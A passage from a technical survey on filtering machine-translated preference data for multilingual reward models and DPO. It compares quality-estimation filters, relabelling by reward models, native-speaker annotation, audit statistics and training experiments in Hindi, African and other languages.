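The filter is worth using only if the model's accuracy is above about 78%. At 90% it is well worth using, but a model near chance discards almost half the data and barely changes the corruption rate.

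Translation quality and reward-model accuracy tend to fall together. When a language has little text, the translator makes more mistakes and the reward model's base model has learned less of the language. A higher flip rate makes a weak filter easier to justify, but even when translation flips 30% of the labels, the break-even accuracy is about 59%, which is higher than Ghosal and colleagues found in most of their tests.

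They raised the accuracy by showing the reward model eight examples of good and bad responses, taken mainly from related languages with more text, such as Hindi and Bengali. A trained retriever picked the examples that most clearly showed the difference between good and bad. Accuracy rose to between 58% and 78%, depending on the model, dataset and language. By the calculation above, that is nearly always enough for data with 30% of labels flipped, but never quite enough for data with 10% flipped.

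Comparing the reward model's choice on each translated pair with its choice on the English original should also reduce false alarms. Gureja and colleagues made this comparison for whole languages and found that no model always made the same choice in another language as in English. The more accurate model wasn't always the more consistent one, as Llama 3 70B was more consistent than Gemma 2 9B but about 5 points less accurate. A filter could drop only the pairs in which the model agrees with the label in English but disagrees after translation. This would keep sound pairs that the model gets wrong in both languages, but it would also keep flipped pairs that the model misjudged in English, so the rule suits data with few flips better than data with many.

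Most of the disagreements with English were in general conversation, and fewer were in reasoning and safety, where the right answer is easier to verify. A relabelling filter would therefore probably remove more conversational pairs than the real errors justify. It also can't reliably catch cultural differences, because a reward model trained on English preferences may well favour the wine over the sweets in Arabic too.

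### Comparing rewards within one language

The filter should compare the two responses, because the same reward score can mean different things in different languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck et al., 2026), eight reward models and judges scored the same content in 23 languages. They tended to give lower-resource languages higher scores, the opposite of the pattern in QE metrics. With one threshold for all languages, set at the median score, the share of responses a reward model accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

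A reward model can score both responses in a pair higher after translation, and pairwise accuracy doesn't reveal this bias. One Skywork model ranked 93% of safety pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed its threshold. In one item, a user asks why free speech leads to hate speech, and the rejected response accepts the premise. That response scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, although the model preferred the chosen response in both languages.

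Zhou and colleagues describe M-RewardBench as professionally translated, but Gureja and colleagues translated it with Google Translate and then filtered the results, so the content was not exactly the same across languages. But translation errors would more likely lower scores than raise them, so they are a poor explanation for the bias.

Because of this bias, a filtering rule such as "keep the pair if the chosen response scores above 2" would be too lenient in Hindi or Hebrew and too strict in English. A reward model used to choose between responses in different languages could also favour one just because of its language.

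### Writing the responses in the target language

A developer can avoid translation damage to the responses by translating only the prompts. *CroCo* does this with 20,000 prompts in each of six European languages. The model to be trained writes 64 responses to each prompt, and the Skywork reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and the rejected one is the response whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average for that prompt. If the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, the rejected response has a score near −2. Such a response is clearly worse but usually still an attempt at the task.

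A mistranslated prompt does little harm here. If "runny" becomes "firm" in Spanish, the model answers a question about firm yolks, and the reward model ranks its answers to that question.

DPO on these pairs improved EuroLLM-9B, an open European model. With Qwen3.6 as judge and a correction for length, the tuned model won 54% to 58% of comparisons with the untuned version in each of seven languages. It also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. When a different model wrote the responses, the gains on standard benchmarks were at most 1.7 points and often absent. Translated responses also come from other models, so they may have a disadvantage that no filter can remove. All the languages were European and written in Latin script, and the study didn't measure how accurately the reward model ranked these responses in each language.

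Yang and colleagues also have the model write its own responses, but they score each one against the original English prompt, with an added instruction to answer in the target language. This carries over what the model learned from English preferences. Agreement with GPT-4o rose from 54% to 57% with the prompt in the target language to the 61% to 69% mentioned above with the English prompt. After two rounds of training, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 4% to 14% in Bengali and from 14% to 30% in Thai, but only from 3% to 6% in Swahili. These figures are not corrected for length, so longer answers may account for part of the gain. A mistranslated prompt does matter here, because the model would answer a question about firm yolks while the reward would be higher for answers about runny ones.

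Both methods replace the original human labels with a model's preferences. They also need a model that can already write the language reasonably well. For a language like Maasai, where even translation systems often invent text, the candidate responses might all be too poor to learn from.

### Translating harmful text

Joshi and colleagues chose Google Translate partly because, unlike many language models, it doesn't refuse to translate harmful text. For the cultural rewriting they chose Mixtral-8x22B, an open language model that doesn't refuse either. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) also used Google Translate to build safety data in ten Indian languages. They kept the source labels and applied consistency checks modelled on CultureGuard's filtering.

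An undetected refusal by the translator can ruin a preference pair. Suppose the chosen response declines to explain how to build a bomb and the rejected one gives instructions. If the translator replaces the instructions with "I can't help with that", both responses are refusals and the contrast is lost. A judge that reads only the target language has no basis for flagging the replacement, which is fluent and harmless. The CultureGuard check would catch it because the original text was unsafe and the translation is safe.

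Conventional translation systems also have drawbacks. Bramhecha and colleagues split long texts at sentence boundaries to stay within the service's length limit, then joined the translations. Splitting can lose context, as sentence-by-sentence scoring does. Their culturally specific texts came from the Hindi part of the CultureGuard data, so the versions in the other languages had been machine-translated twice, and either translation could have changed what made a text harmful.

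## Annotation by native speakers

Reward models and LLM judges estimate which response people would prefer, while native speakers can state their preference directly. The definition of a corrupted pair is also based on native speakers' judgement. They can rate a translation against its English source, relabel a translated pair, or compare responses that a person or model wrote directly in their language.

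### What each job can find

Raters read the English text beside its translation. A careful rater will notice that the translation dropped the "no" from the honey advice. But the same rater should give full marks to an accurate translation that erases the contrast in a pair, as a QE metric would.

In relabelling, annotators read the prompt and both responses in their own language, without seeing the English text or the original label, and pick the better response or call a tie. They don't need to know English. Relabelling can expose every kind of corrupted pair, but it doesn't show what caused the corruption. It also saves data, because a relabeller can keep a flipped pair by swapping "chosen" and "rejected", while a filter would discard it.

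| Problem | Rating translations | Relabelling the pair | Comparing native responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen response loses its "no" | Finds it | Finds it | Doesn't arise |
| The translator repairs a clumsy rejected response | Only if the rater looks for it | Finds it, as a tie | Doesn't arise |
| The prompt asks for an English rhyme | Rarely | Finds it | Doesn't arise |
| The new readers prefer the other response | No | Finds it | Doesn't arise |
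| Both responses read like translations | Finds it, if asked about fluency | No | Mostly avoids it |
| Neither response suits the new readers | No | No | Avoids it, if the responses vary enough |

The last row matters most for culture. Suppose one English answer about what to bring to dinner recommends wine and the other recommends beer. A reader who doesn't drink can still pick one, but the label will have little to do with what they wanted.

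In some projects, native speakers check both translation quality and safety. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write safe and unsafe prompts in English about life in particular African countries, with suitable answers. Google Translate then translated these into ten languages, including Twi, Hausa and Wolof. Native speakers reviewed the translations for meaning and naturalness, and checked that unsafe prompts were still unsafe and that the answers to them were still refusals.

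People are especially useful for annotating safety data because some LLM judges often fail to return a judgement on it. When Azime and colleagues tested LLM judges on unsafe prompts in African languages, 71% of Claude Fable 5's judgements failed or were blocked. The rate was 0.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose rate in English was 5%.

Native speakers can also change the content. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), native speakers reviewed safety prompts translated into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then rewrote them to fit local circumstances. In a preference pair, a rewritten prompt may no longer match the old responses, so rewriting comes close to making new data.

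Human checks can be much stricter than automatic filters. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a Polish project that machine-translated English preference data and had large open models correct the results. After human quality control, the project kept only about 5% of the translated examples, because of problems such as shifts in meaning and unnatural language. The FAITH filter, by comparison, kept 40% to 50% of the Hindi pairs. A checker can reject a pair for clumsy Polish alone, so the Polish figure doesn't mean that 95% of the labels were wrong. It suggests that requiring both natural text and correct labels may leave very little data. The project went on to build a preference corpus in Polish.

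### Preference data collected in the language

Several recent projects collected preferences without translating responses:

- The French government runs a public website where visitors compare answers from anonymous models, which *compar:IA* (2026) describes.
- Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released Meta's Community Alignment dataset, with paid annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.
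- Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected comparisons at NVIDIA for prompts that real users had written.
- Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, invited Basque speakers to compare models for two weeks.
- Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *IndoPref*, had native speakers write Indonesian prompts and rate five models' responses to each.

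| Source | Languages | Size | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| *compar:IA* | About 89% French | Over 250,000 votes by February 2026 | General public |
| Zhang and colleagues | 66% Italian, French, Portuguese or Hindi, the rest English | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 |
| Wang and colleagues, multilingual part | 13 widely used languages | 8,063 comparisons | 3 to 5 for each |
| Sainz and colleagues | Basque | 12,890 preferences | About 1,680 |
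| Wiyono and colleagues | Indonesian | 4,099 pairs from 522 prompts | Two groups |

Most of this data is in languages with plenty of text. Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference and Indonesian only 2%, or about 170 comparisons. None of the five covers an African language. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) reports a larger effort in speech, with over 120,000 comparisons of synthetic voices by more than 1,900 native raters in ten Indian languages. These comparisons can't train a text model, but they show that a project can recruit native raters in India on a large scale.

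The Basque project shows that a small language community can produce a useful amount of data quickly. Participants judged content and language separately, and answered a third question about overall quality if the two judgments conflicted. The separate judgments showed that the project's own 70-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on language but was behind both on content. The same two questions would suit translated pairs, where they could show whether a label changed because of a response's content or its poor language.

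Sainz and colleagues offered prizes for activity, which attracted people who clicked through comparisons to win, and the team banned those it identified. It accepted Basque speakers at any level, but most of the preferences came from people with high or native proficiency. The team released the preferences but didn't train a model on them, so their value as alignment data is untested.

Even when native speakers give the preferences, the responses they compare may not differ in ways they care about. In a separate survey of 15,000 people, Zhang and colleagues found wide differences in values within each of the five countries. The English answers of 21 language models covered only 41% of the range of preferences people expressed. When a model wrote four answers independently, one of them expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a single model to write four answers "that represent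 diverse values" raised this to 60%, and Community Alignment uses responses of this kind. English datasets built from independent samples presumably have the same gap, which remains after translation.

### Native and translated data compared

Nobody appears to have compared a model trained on native preference pairs with one trained on translated pairs, all else being equal. The closest experiment uses instruction data, meaning prompts with a single good answer. Limkonchotiwat, Tuchinda and colleagues (2025) collected 35,014 Thai examples for *WangchanThaiInstruct*, which people had written from Thai websites about law, medicine, finance and retail. They then compared models trained on equal amounts of data, for example 10,000 translated examples versus 5,000 translated and 5,000 native ones. The models with native data did better on the team's own test questions and on other Thai benchmarks.

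This is decent evidence for using native data, but it only weakly suggests that translation itself is a problem. Specialists had checked the Thai answers, and the native examples covered different topics from the translated sets, so quality and subject matter changed along with the language. Subject matter clearly affects accuracy. On open questions, Gemini 2.0 was right 79% of the time in general but only 62% of the time on questions specific to Thailand, such as one about Thai building permits. Data translated from English would contain few questions like that.

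Sainz and colleagues compared tests rather than training data, checking which Basque benchmarks ranked models in the same order as the Basque participants did. The match was particularly close for benchmarks that people had written in Basque, more so than for translated ones. Some of these also test local knowledge, which participants may have asked about, so the topic could again be part of the reason.

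Translated benchmarks may overstate reward models' accuracy, based on the Indonesian data. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M picked the response that native speakers preferred 71.7% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the twelve models tested, did so 74.3% of the time. A related Skywork model averaged 88.2% on M-RewardBench, which is translated. The two sets of pairs also differ in difficulty, so translation may not be the cause of the gap. Still, a relabelling filter needed an accuracy of about 78% to be worth using on data with 10% of labels flipped, and none of the twelve models reached that in Indonesian.

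### How far to trust human labels

To select raters for their African translation data, Li and colleagues had candidates score 22 test translations, two of them repeats. For each language pair, they chose two people who scored the repeats consistently and whose scores were usually within 20 points of each other on a 100-point scale. Both then rated the same 300 translations. The Spearman correlation between their ratings ranged from 0.107 (English to Zulu) to 0.776 (English to Kikuyu), and was 0.772 for English to Twi.

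A figure of 0.107 looks like carelessness, but it may only mean that the translations were all about equally good. Suppose each rater's score is the true quality plus an independent error. If $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of true quality and $\sigma_e$ that of the errors, the Pearson correlation between two raters is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If both pairs of raters are equally careful, with errors of 10 points, a quality spread of 17 points gives a correlation of 0.74 and a spread of 6 points gives 0.26. Li and colleagues measured Pearson correlations of 0.735 for Kikuyu and 0.249 for Zulu. Zulu translations generally scored high and Kikuyu ones much lower, which is consistent with a narrower spread for Zulu but doesn't prove it. A narrower spread would also explain how the Zulu raters passed the entry test, since two scores near the top of the scale are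 rarely 20 points apart. As a precaution, Li and colleagues kept Zulu out of the test set and filtered its ratings before using them for training.

Low agreement between raters limits how well any metric can correlate with their scores. Under the same assumptions, a metric that matched the true quality of every translation would have a correlation of $\sqrt{r}$ with a single rater, which is 0.86 for Kikuyu and 0.50 for Zulu. A metric with a correlation of 0.45 in both languages would therefore be close to perfect in Zulu, but a developer might conclude that it was mediocre in both.

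Errors in yes-or-no labels have a similar effect on the measured recall of a filter for corrupted pairs. Suppose 10% of pairs are corrupted, and an annotator misjudges 10% of the corrupted pairs and 10% of the sound ones. The annotator then labels 18% of all pairs corrupted, but half of those are sound. A filter that dropped exactly the corrupted pairs would appear to have a recall of only 50%. With a majority vote of three such annotators who err independently, its apparent recall rises to 79%.

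High published agreement also needs careful interpretation, because teams often raise it before reporting it. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations that agreed most on each item and dropped items where even those were far apart. The multilingual part then had a weighted kappa of 0.857. In Azime and colleagues' project, teams with low agreement on the safety labels were told that it was low, but not on which items, and reviewed their work. All three annotators then agreed on 98.8% of items on average. Both procedures probably improved the labels, but neither figure shows how often two new annotators would agree.

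Showing annotators a suggested answer can also inflate agreement. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to false statements, native speakers of German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba started from labels that a lead annotator had made on English machine translations. Pairs of native speakers agreed well (a kappa of 0.89 in Yoruba), perhaps partly because both had seen the same suggestions. They still changed some labels. Both German annotators, for instance, decided that the German words for "vivid" and "practical" were not praise. Someone who reads only an English translation can therefore misjudge a response.

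Some disagreement reflects differing preferences rather than error. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts so that researchers could study how preferences differ. A single native speaker's disagreement with an English label is therefore weak evidence that translation corrupted the label.

### What annotation costs

Li and colleagues paid about 590 dollars for 3,300 sentence ratings, or 18 cents each. Translating a sentence from scratch cost about 47 cents.

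Comparing two long responses takes far more reading than checking a sentence against its translation, which might total 250 characters. In the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, the conversation leading up to the responses averaged 2,110 characters and each response 1,157, or about 4,400 characters per comparison. At the same price per character, a comparison would cost about 3.20 dollars. The annotator also has to keep both responses in mind and may need to check facts. Wang and colleagues encouraged their annotators to search the internet and asked for a written reason for each choice.

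Hourly pay gives a similar estimate. Zhang and colleagues paid between 28 and 90 dollars an hour, depending on country and education. If a comparison takes five minutes, each one costs between 2.30 and 7.50 dollars.

At 3.20 dollars per judgement, judging each of 150,000 translated pairs once would cost 480,000 dollars. Judging a sample of 200 pairs once would cost 640 dollars, and judging each pair three times would cost 1,920 dollars. Few developers of models for small languages can pay for the whole dataset, but many could afford the sample.

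### An audit of 200 pairs

Suppose a developer draws 200 translated pairs at random in one language. Two native speakers choose the better response in each pair, or call a tie, without seeing the original label or the QE scores. A third native speaker decides the pairs on which they disagree. Some of the resulting verdicts will differ from the label for reasons unrelated to translation, as happened with M-RewardBench. A bilingual speaker therefore reads the English version of each pair where the native speakers' verdict differs from the label, and sets aside those whose label was already doubtful in English.

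If 30 corrupted pairs remain, the estimated corruption rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of

$$0.15 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 0.15 \pm 0.05$$

or roughly 10% to 20%. In a dataset of 150,000 pairs, that means between 15,000 and 30,000 corrupted ones. The interval allows for the luck of the draw but not for annotators' mistakes.

The developer can also test a QE filter on the same 200 pairs, by ranking them by their lowest QE score, as in the minimum rule, and counting how many corrupted pairs each possible threshold would remove. The table shows two invented outcomes. "Worth" is the equivalent number of clean pairs, calculated with the earlier formula for random flips.

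| Pairs dropped | Useful QE: corrupted pairs among them | Worth of the rest | Useless QE: corrupted pairs among them | Worth of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Lowest 20 | 12 | 115 | 3 | 88 |
| Lowest 40 | 18 | 116 | 6 | 78 |
| Lowest 80 | 23 | 94 | 12 | 59 |

Where QE is useful, the developer should set the threshold to drop 10% to 20% of pairs. The difference between 115 and 116 is too small to choose between them. A filter that drops 40% does more harm than good by this measure, even though it catches more corrupted pairs than the others. Where QE is useless, the dropped pairs are corrupted no more often than the rest, so every threshold wastes data. A filter that drops 40 pairs has to catch at least 13 of the 30 corrupted ones to break even.

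A sample of this size can rule out a good filter but not a slightly helpful one. If the scores are unrelated to corruption (a true AUROC of 0.5), a sample with 30 corrupted and 170 sound pairs will usually give an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.61. A measured value of 0.75 is therefore clear evidence that QE works in that language, but 0.55 is not.

The developer can find more corrupted pairs in a second batch by oversampling the lowest-scoring pairs. In the useful case, 45% of the lowest-scoring fifth is corrupted, compared with 7.5% of the rest. Taking 100 pairs from each group would yield about 52 corrupted pairs, compared with 30 in a random sample of 200. The developer can still estimate the overall corruption rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of the dataset: 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 15%.

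It also helps to record why each pair is corrupted. If 12 of the 30 have accurate translations, even a perfect translation metric could catch only the other 18.

The developer can reuse the labels to compare several metrics, or a judge with a metric, without more annotation. But whichever does best on 30 corrupted pairs is probably ahead partly by luck, and the same goes for the best of several thresholds. The developer should check the winner on pairs that weren't used to choose it.

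## What filtering does to the trained model

An audit measures how many corrupted pairs a filter removes, but not whether a model trained on the remaining pairs is better. The filter also discards sound pairs and changes the mix of topics, so developers have to train models with and without it to find out. Paul and colleagues did this for Hindi.

### The Hindi experiment

Paul and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Hindi base model with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. Both stages mixed English data with Hindi translations of it. They trained some models on all 200,000 translated examples at each stage, and others only on those that passed the FAITH filter, in which an LLM judge rates each translation. The filter kept 100,000 of Llama's translations at each stage. It kept 90,000 of Google's for fine-tuning and 80,000 for DPO.

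The tests covered maths problems (GSM8K-Hi), instructions that a program can check (IFEval-Hi), multi-turn conversations (MTBench-Hi) and open-ended questions (SubjectiveEval). GPT-4o graded the last two. The judge used for filtering also rated the fluency of the models' answers.

| Test | Llama, all data | Llama, filtered | Google, all data | Google, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Hi | 44.28% | 43.44% | 43.59% | 43.44% |
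| IFEval-Hi | 57.10% | 55.51% | 58.84% | 55.67% |
| MTBench-Hi (out of 10) | 4.51 | 4.97 | 5.01 | 4.62 |
| SubjectiveEval (out of 5) | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.24 | 4.37 |
| Fluency (out of 5) | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.42 | 4.39 |

Filtering slightly lowered the maths and instruction scores with both translators. On MTBench-Hi, it helped with Llama's translations and hurt with Google's. This difference is probably due to chance, because the team used only 40 of the test's 200 prompts. The score also varied across their other runs: after fine-tuning alone, models trained on 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 filtered examples from Llama scored 4.67, 4.30 and 4.66.

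Fluency hardly changed, even though the same judge had selected the filtered data partly for fluency. This is some evidence that filtering doesn't make a model's writing more natural, at least in Hindi and with translations this good.

Paul and colleagues conclude that filtering makes training more efficient, since a model trained on the filtered half of the data did about as well as one trained on all of it. But they didn't train a model on a random half. If that model had done equally well, the judge's ratings would have added nothing, and the saving would have come only from using less data.

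With English data alone, the fine-tuned model solved 30.1% of the maths problems. Adding 20,000 filtered Hindi examples from Llama raised this to 38.7%. The score was 42.2% with 60,000 examples and 40.9% with 100,000. If scores level off at around 60,000 examples, 100,000 randomly chosen examples would probably have been enough too.

Maths is the only test where the unfiltered data did better every time. Without DPO, models trained on all 200,000 examples scored 43.4% with Llama's translations and 44.5% with Google's. Models trained on 100,000 filtered examples scored 40.9% with Llama's and 40.7% with Google's. Either the additional data helped or the filter removed useful maths examples.

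It is also unclear whether filtering the preference pairs had any effect, because the team filtered the data for both training stages together. A change in the fine-tuned model would change the result of DPO even if the preference data stayed the same. The English data may also have hidden some of the effect of filtering. The fine-tuning mix included about 200,000 English examples, so filtering reduced the Hindi share from a half to a third and the size of the whole set by only a quarter.

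No model was trained on data selected by a QE metric. Even if one had been, QE metrics cover Hindi comparatively well, so the result would be weak evidence about Twi or Maasai.

### Filtering data for guard models

Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of filtering on their guard model. Adding what they call quality filtering raised its average F1 from 83.12 to 84.17 across eight tests:

| Test | Without the added filtering | With it |
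|---|---|---|
| XSafety | 62.77 | 66.97 |
| RTP-LX | 89.97 | 91.49 |
| MultiJail | 93.94 | 95.36 |
| Aya Red-teaming | 95.52 | 96.79 |
| CultureGuard, prompts | 85.43 | 85.15 |
| CultureGuard, responses | 84.57 | 85.48 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, prompts | 79.35 | 79.25 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, responses | 73.44 | 72.89 |

The whole gain comes from the first four tests, and half of it from XSafety alone. The changes in the other four cancel out almost exactly.

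The tests that improved seem to consist almost entirely of harmful prompts. For XSafety, MultiJail and Aya Red-teaming, the published non-English F1 scores match $2r/(1+r)$, the value for perfect precision at recall $r$. Precision is perfect when a test has no safe prompts to flag wrongly. A guard model that called everything harmful would get a perfect score on such a test, so the filtering may just have made the model more likely to flag prompts.

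The English results on XSafety fit this explanation. Recall rose from 77.3% to 80.7%, but F1 barely moved, which means precision fell from about 74% to 72%.

The results by language are more favourable to filtering. On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts, scores rose by 4.7 points in Arabic, 4.5 in Thai and 3.1 in Hindi, but hardly changed in English, French and Spanish. A filter should help most where translation is weakest. However, Arabic, Thai and Hindi also started with the lowest scores, so they had the most room to improve.

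Like the Hindi experiment, this one did not include a model trained on a random sample of the same size. Joshi and colleagues also describe their earlier variants as using some filtering, so the comparison may understate the effect of the full procedure. Their procedure checks the safety label directly, so a benefit from it would not show that QE helps.

### Filtering with QE to train translation systems

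Researchers have tested QE filtering most thoroughly on data for training translation systems. Peter, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023), in *There's no Data Like Better Data*, included the random control that the Hindi experiment lacks. They took WMT's training data for three language pairs, between 34 million and 293 million sentence pairs each, and trained systems on all of it, on a random half and on the half that a QE metric scored highest. The table gives COMET scores on WMT's 2023 test sets, with CometKiwi as the filter:

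| Training data | English to German | English to Japanese | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.8 | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Random half | 80.8 | 80.7 | 79.3 |
| Best half by CometKiwi | 82.9 | 83.7 | 82.5 |

The random half makes it possible to split the effect of filtering into two parts:

$$\text{filtered} - \text{all} = \underbrace{(\text{random half} - \text{all})}_{\text{cost of less data}} + \underbrace{(\text{filtered} - \text{random half})}_{\text{benefit of selection}}$$

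For English to German, losing half the data lowered the score by 1.0 point and selecting the right half raised it by 2.1, for a net gain of 1.1. The Hindi experiment measured only the net effect. A net effect near zero could mean that a useful filter made up for the lost data, or that neither the filter nor the lost data mattered.

COMET and CometKiwi were trained on similar human ratings, which could bias the evaluation towards the filtered systems. But Peter and colleagues found the same trends with BLEU and chrF, which measure overlap with a reference translation. On scientific talks, an unusual topic for these systems, filtering helped little or not at all in most translation directions.

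These results also depend on the kind of data. Much of it came from web pages, where the two sides of a pair may not be translations of each other. In one example, the English text is about flights from Tallinn to Stockholm and the German text is about flights from Tallinn to Friedrichshafen. Preference data translated by a good system would contain fewer such errors, so a filter would have less to remove.

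*Improving Translation Quality by Selecting Better Data for LLM Fine-Tuning* compared smaller sets. For English to Japanese, all four models got better COMET scores when trained on the 10,000 pairs that CometKiwi scored highest than on 10,000 random pairs. For Japanese to English, only two of the four did. The experiment used a single random seed, and its tables give identical scores for different models in several places, so it adds little evidence.

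### Filtering for 19 African languages

Gritta, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM*, tested filters on data that resemble translated preference data more closely. They used NLLB-3.3B to translate English text into 19 African languages. For each language, they selected the 2 million best translations according to each of three QE metrics or a combination of them, and used these to fine-tune a 2-billion-parameter language model. The table shows how much the resulting translations improved compared with those of a model trained on a random 2 million per language:

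| Metric used as filter | Measured by SSA-COMET | Measured by MetricX | Measured by chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-COMET | 4.85% | 5.84% | 1.22% |
| AfriCOMET | 3.02% | 4.52% | 0% |
| MetricX | 2.25% | 13.3% | −0.16% |
| All three combined | 4.32% | 9.57% | 0.73% |

No filter was best on every measure. Selecting data with SSA-COMET gave the best SSA-COMET scores, and selecting it with MetricX gave the best MetricX scores, so part of the gain reflects the biases of the metric itself. Gains were at most 1.2% on chrF++, which was not used for filtering. For translation into English, the random data even gave higher chrF++ scores than the filtered sets (52.9 against 51.7 to 52.3 on one test), although the filtered sets gave better results on the learned metrics.

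Gritta and colleagues suggest that the gains were moderate because the synthetic translations were already good. Their other runs support this. With noisy data from public collections, training on a filtered set of 1.76 billion tokens worked as well as training on all 44.93 billion, a 96% reduction. With synthetic translations, the best model came from the loosest of the three thresholds they compared, which kept 32 billion tokens. At the stricter thresholds, the loss of data outweighed the gain in quality.

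To combine the metrics, they measured each score against the scores of human translations in the same direction:

$$z = 0.6745 \times \frac{x - \tilde x}{\text{MAD}}$$

Here $x$ is the score of a translation, $\tilde x$ is the median score of the human translations, and MAD is the median distance of their scores from $\tilde x$. The constant makes $z$ comparable to an ordinary standard score. The sign of $z$ is reversed for MetricX, where lower scores are better. If human translations have a median score of 0.60 and a MAD of 0.05, a machine translation that scores 0.50 has a $z$ of −1.35. The combined score is the average of the three $z$ values.

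A developer could set thresholds for preference data in this way. Like thresholds based on FLORES-200, these would correct a shifted score scale but not poor ranking. Gritta and colleagues note that the QE metrics had training data for only some of the 19 languages, and they leave the effect on the others to future work.

They also found that the direction of scoring matters. A metric gives a different score when the English is entered as the source and the Yoruba as the translation than when the two are swapped. Filtering with scores from the wrong direction worsened results by 12.0% on MetricX and 3.1% on SSA-COMET but made no difference on chrF++, so only the learned metrics support this finding. For preference data translated from English, the English should be entered as the source.

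### Why the results carry over only in part

A translation system learns to imitate the translations in its training data, so a bad translation teaches it to translate badly. Supervised fine-tuning on translated answers works in much the same way. *XL-Suite* (2025) scored translated answers sentence by sentence with the QE model CometKiwi-XL to select good ones for fine-tuning. Base models improved steadily up to about 8,000 examples and then levelled off, but these gains came from the whole procedure and can't be credited to the filter.

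DPO depends on the difference between two responses. If both translations contain the same awkward phrase, training raises the probability of that phrase in one response and lowers it in the other, so much of the effect cancels. Removing such pairs would therefore help DPO less than it would help train a translation system. A translation can also be accurate but lose the difference between the two responses, which makes the pair useless for DPO even though it would do no harm in translation training data.

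The datasets also differ in size. The 2023 study still had 146 million sentence pairs after discarding half of its German data, but a developer who starts with 20,000 preference pairs can't discard the same share and still have enough.

### What else a filter removes

A filter that rejects one kind of text more often than others changes what the model learns about. Suppose 10% of a dataset concerns code, and the filter passes 20% of the code pairs and 60% of the others. Code then makes up 3.6% of the filtered data. The loss may be justified if most of the code pairs were damaged, but the model will still train on less code.

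Such losses can happen even when the translations are sound. Peter and colleagues found that their QE metric, BleurtQE, rejected many Bible verses, probably because the archaic language differed from its training data. Legal texts, poetry or dialect could be rejected for the same reason. In preference data, prompts with unusual wording, technical notation or strict format requirements are probably most at risk, and these are often the hard ones. This might explain why filtering lowered IFEval-Hi scores with both translators, though nobody has tested it.

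Filtering could also remove much of the safety data. Google translated the 10,000 unsafe Hindi pairs, and if they passed at the same 40% rate as the preference data it translated, only 4,000 would remain. Refusals by the judge could reduce that number further.

BleurtQE slightly favoured longer sentences, raising the average length in the English and German data from 14.4 to 15.5 words, although length bias usually penalises long answers.

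Obvious faults can survive filtering. Peter and colleagues mixed real sentence pairs with an equal number of deliberately damaged ones and used BleurtQE to discard half of the total. BleurtQE kept 44% of the pairs in the wrong language, and 48% or 64% of the untranslated ones, depending on which side had been copied. Random selection would have kept about 50% of each. Bicleaner AI, a tool built to clean web data, removed all the wrong-language and untranslated pairs.

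### Uneven losses between languages

Filtering real data also causes uneven losses like those in the invented four-language example. Gritta and colleagues started with 3.5 million pairs from public collections for Southern Sotho and 3.3 million for Wolof. Their best filtered set from these collections for translation from English had 23,000 pairs for Southern Sotho and 868,000 for Wolof. In a separate set of Asian and European languages, a CometKiwi threshold of 0.6 kept 65% of the pairs for Icelandic and 96% for Urdu.

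Languages with little data therefore don't always lose the largest share of it, but losing the same share can hurt them most. In the Hindi experiment, the first 20,000 examples raised the maths score by 8.6 points, and the next 80,000 raised it by only 2.2. A filter that keeps a tenth of the pairs would leave 20,000 of 200,000 in a large dataset, but only 2,000 of 20,000 in a small one. If other languages follow a similar curve, the filter would do much more damage to the model trained on the small dataset.

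Work on pretraining data also suggests choosing the retention rate separately for each language. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that keeping 15% of the French and Spanish text worked better than keeping 10%. For Arabic, keeping 56% worked best, and keeping less made the model worse. *FineWeb2* (2025) sets its thresholds from the distribution of scores in each language, and it excluded any method of setting them that removed more than 75% of the data. These filters rate plain text rather than translations, so the percentages don't apply to preference pairs, but a limit on how much a filter may remove would be easy to adopt.

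### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A fair test of a QE filter on preference data would start every model from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and filter only the DPO data. The English data, the number of training steps and the settings would also stay the same. Four versions of the translated data would then separate the possible effects:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| All pairs and a random half | The cost of having less data |
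| A random half and a random half with the filtered set's mix of topics and lengths | The effect of changing the mix |
| That matched half and the half with the best QE scores | The benefit of selecting by QE, apart from the mix |

The developer could also use an LLM judge or a reward model to select half of the data, and compare that filter with QE at the same retention rate. In a multilingual dataset, each language should have the same number of pairs in every half. Otherwise a filter might seem to work in Hindi only because it removed data in Twi.

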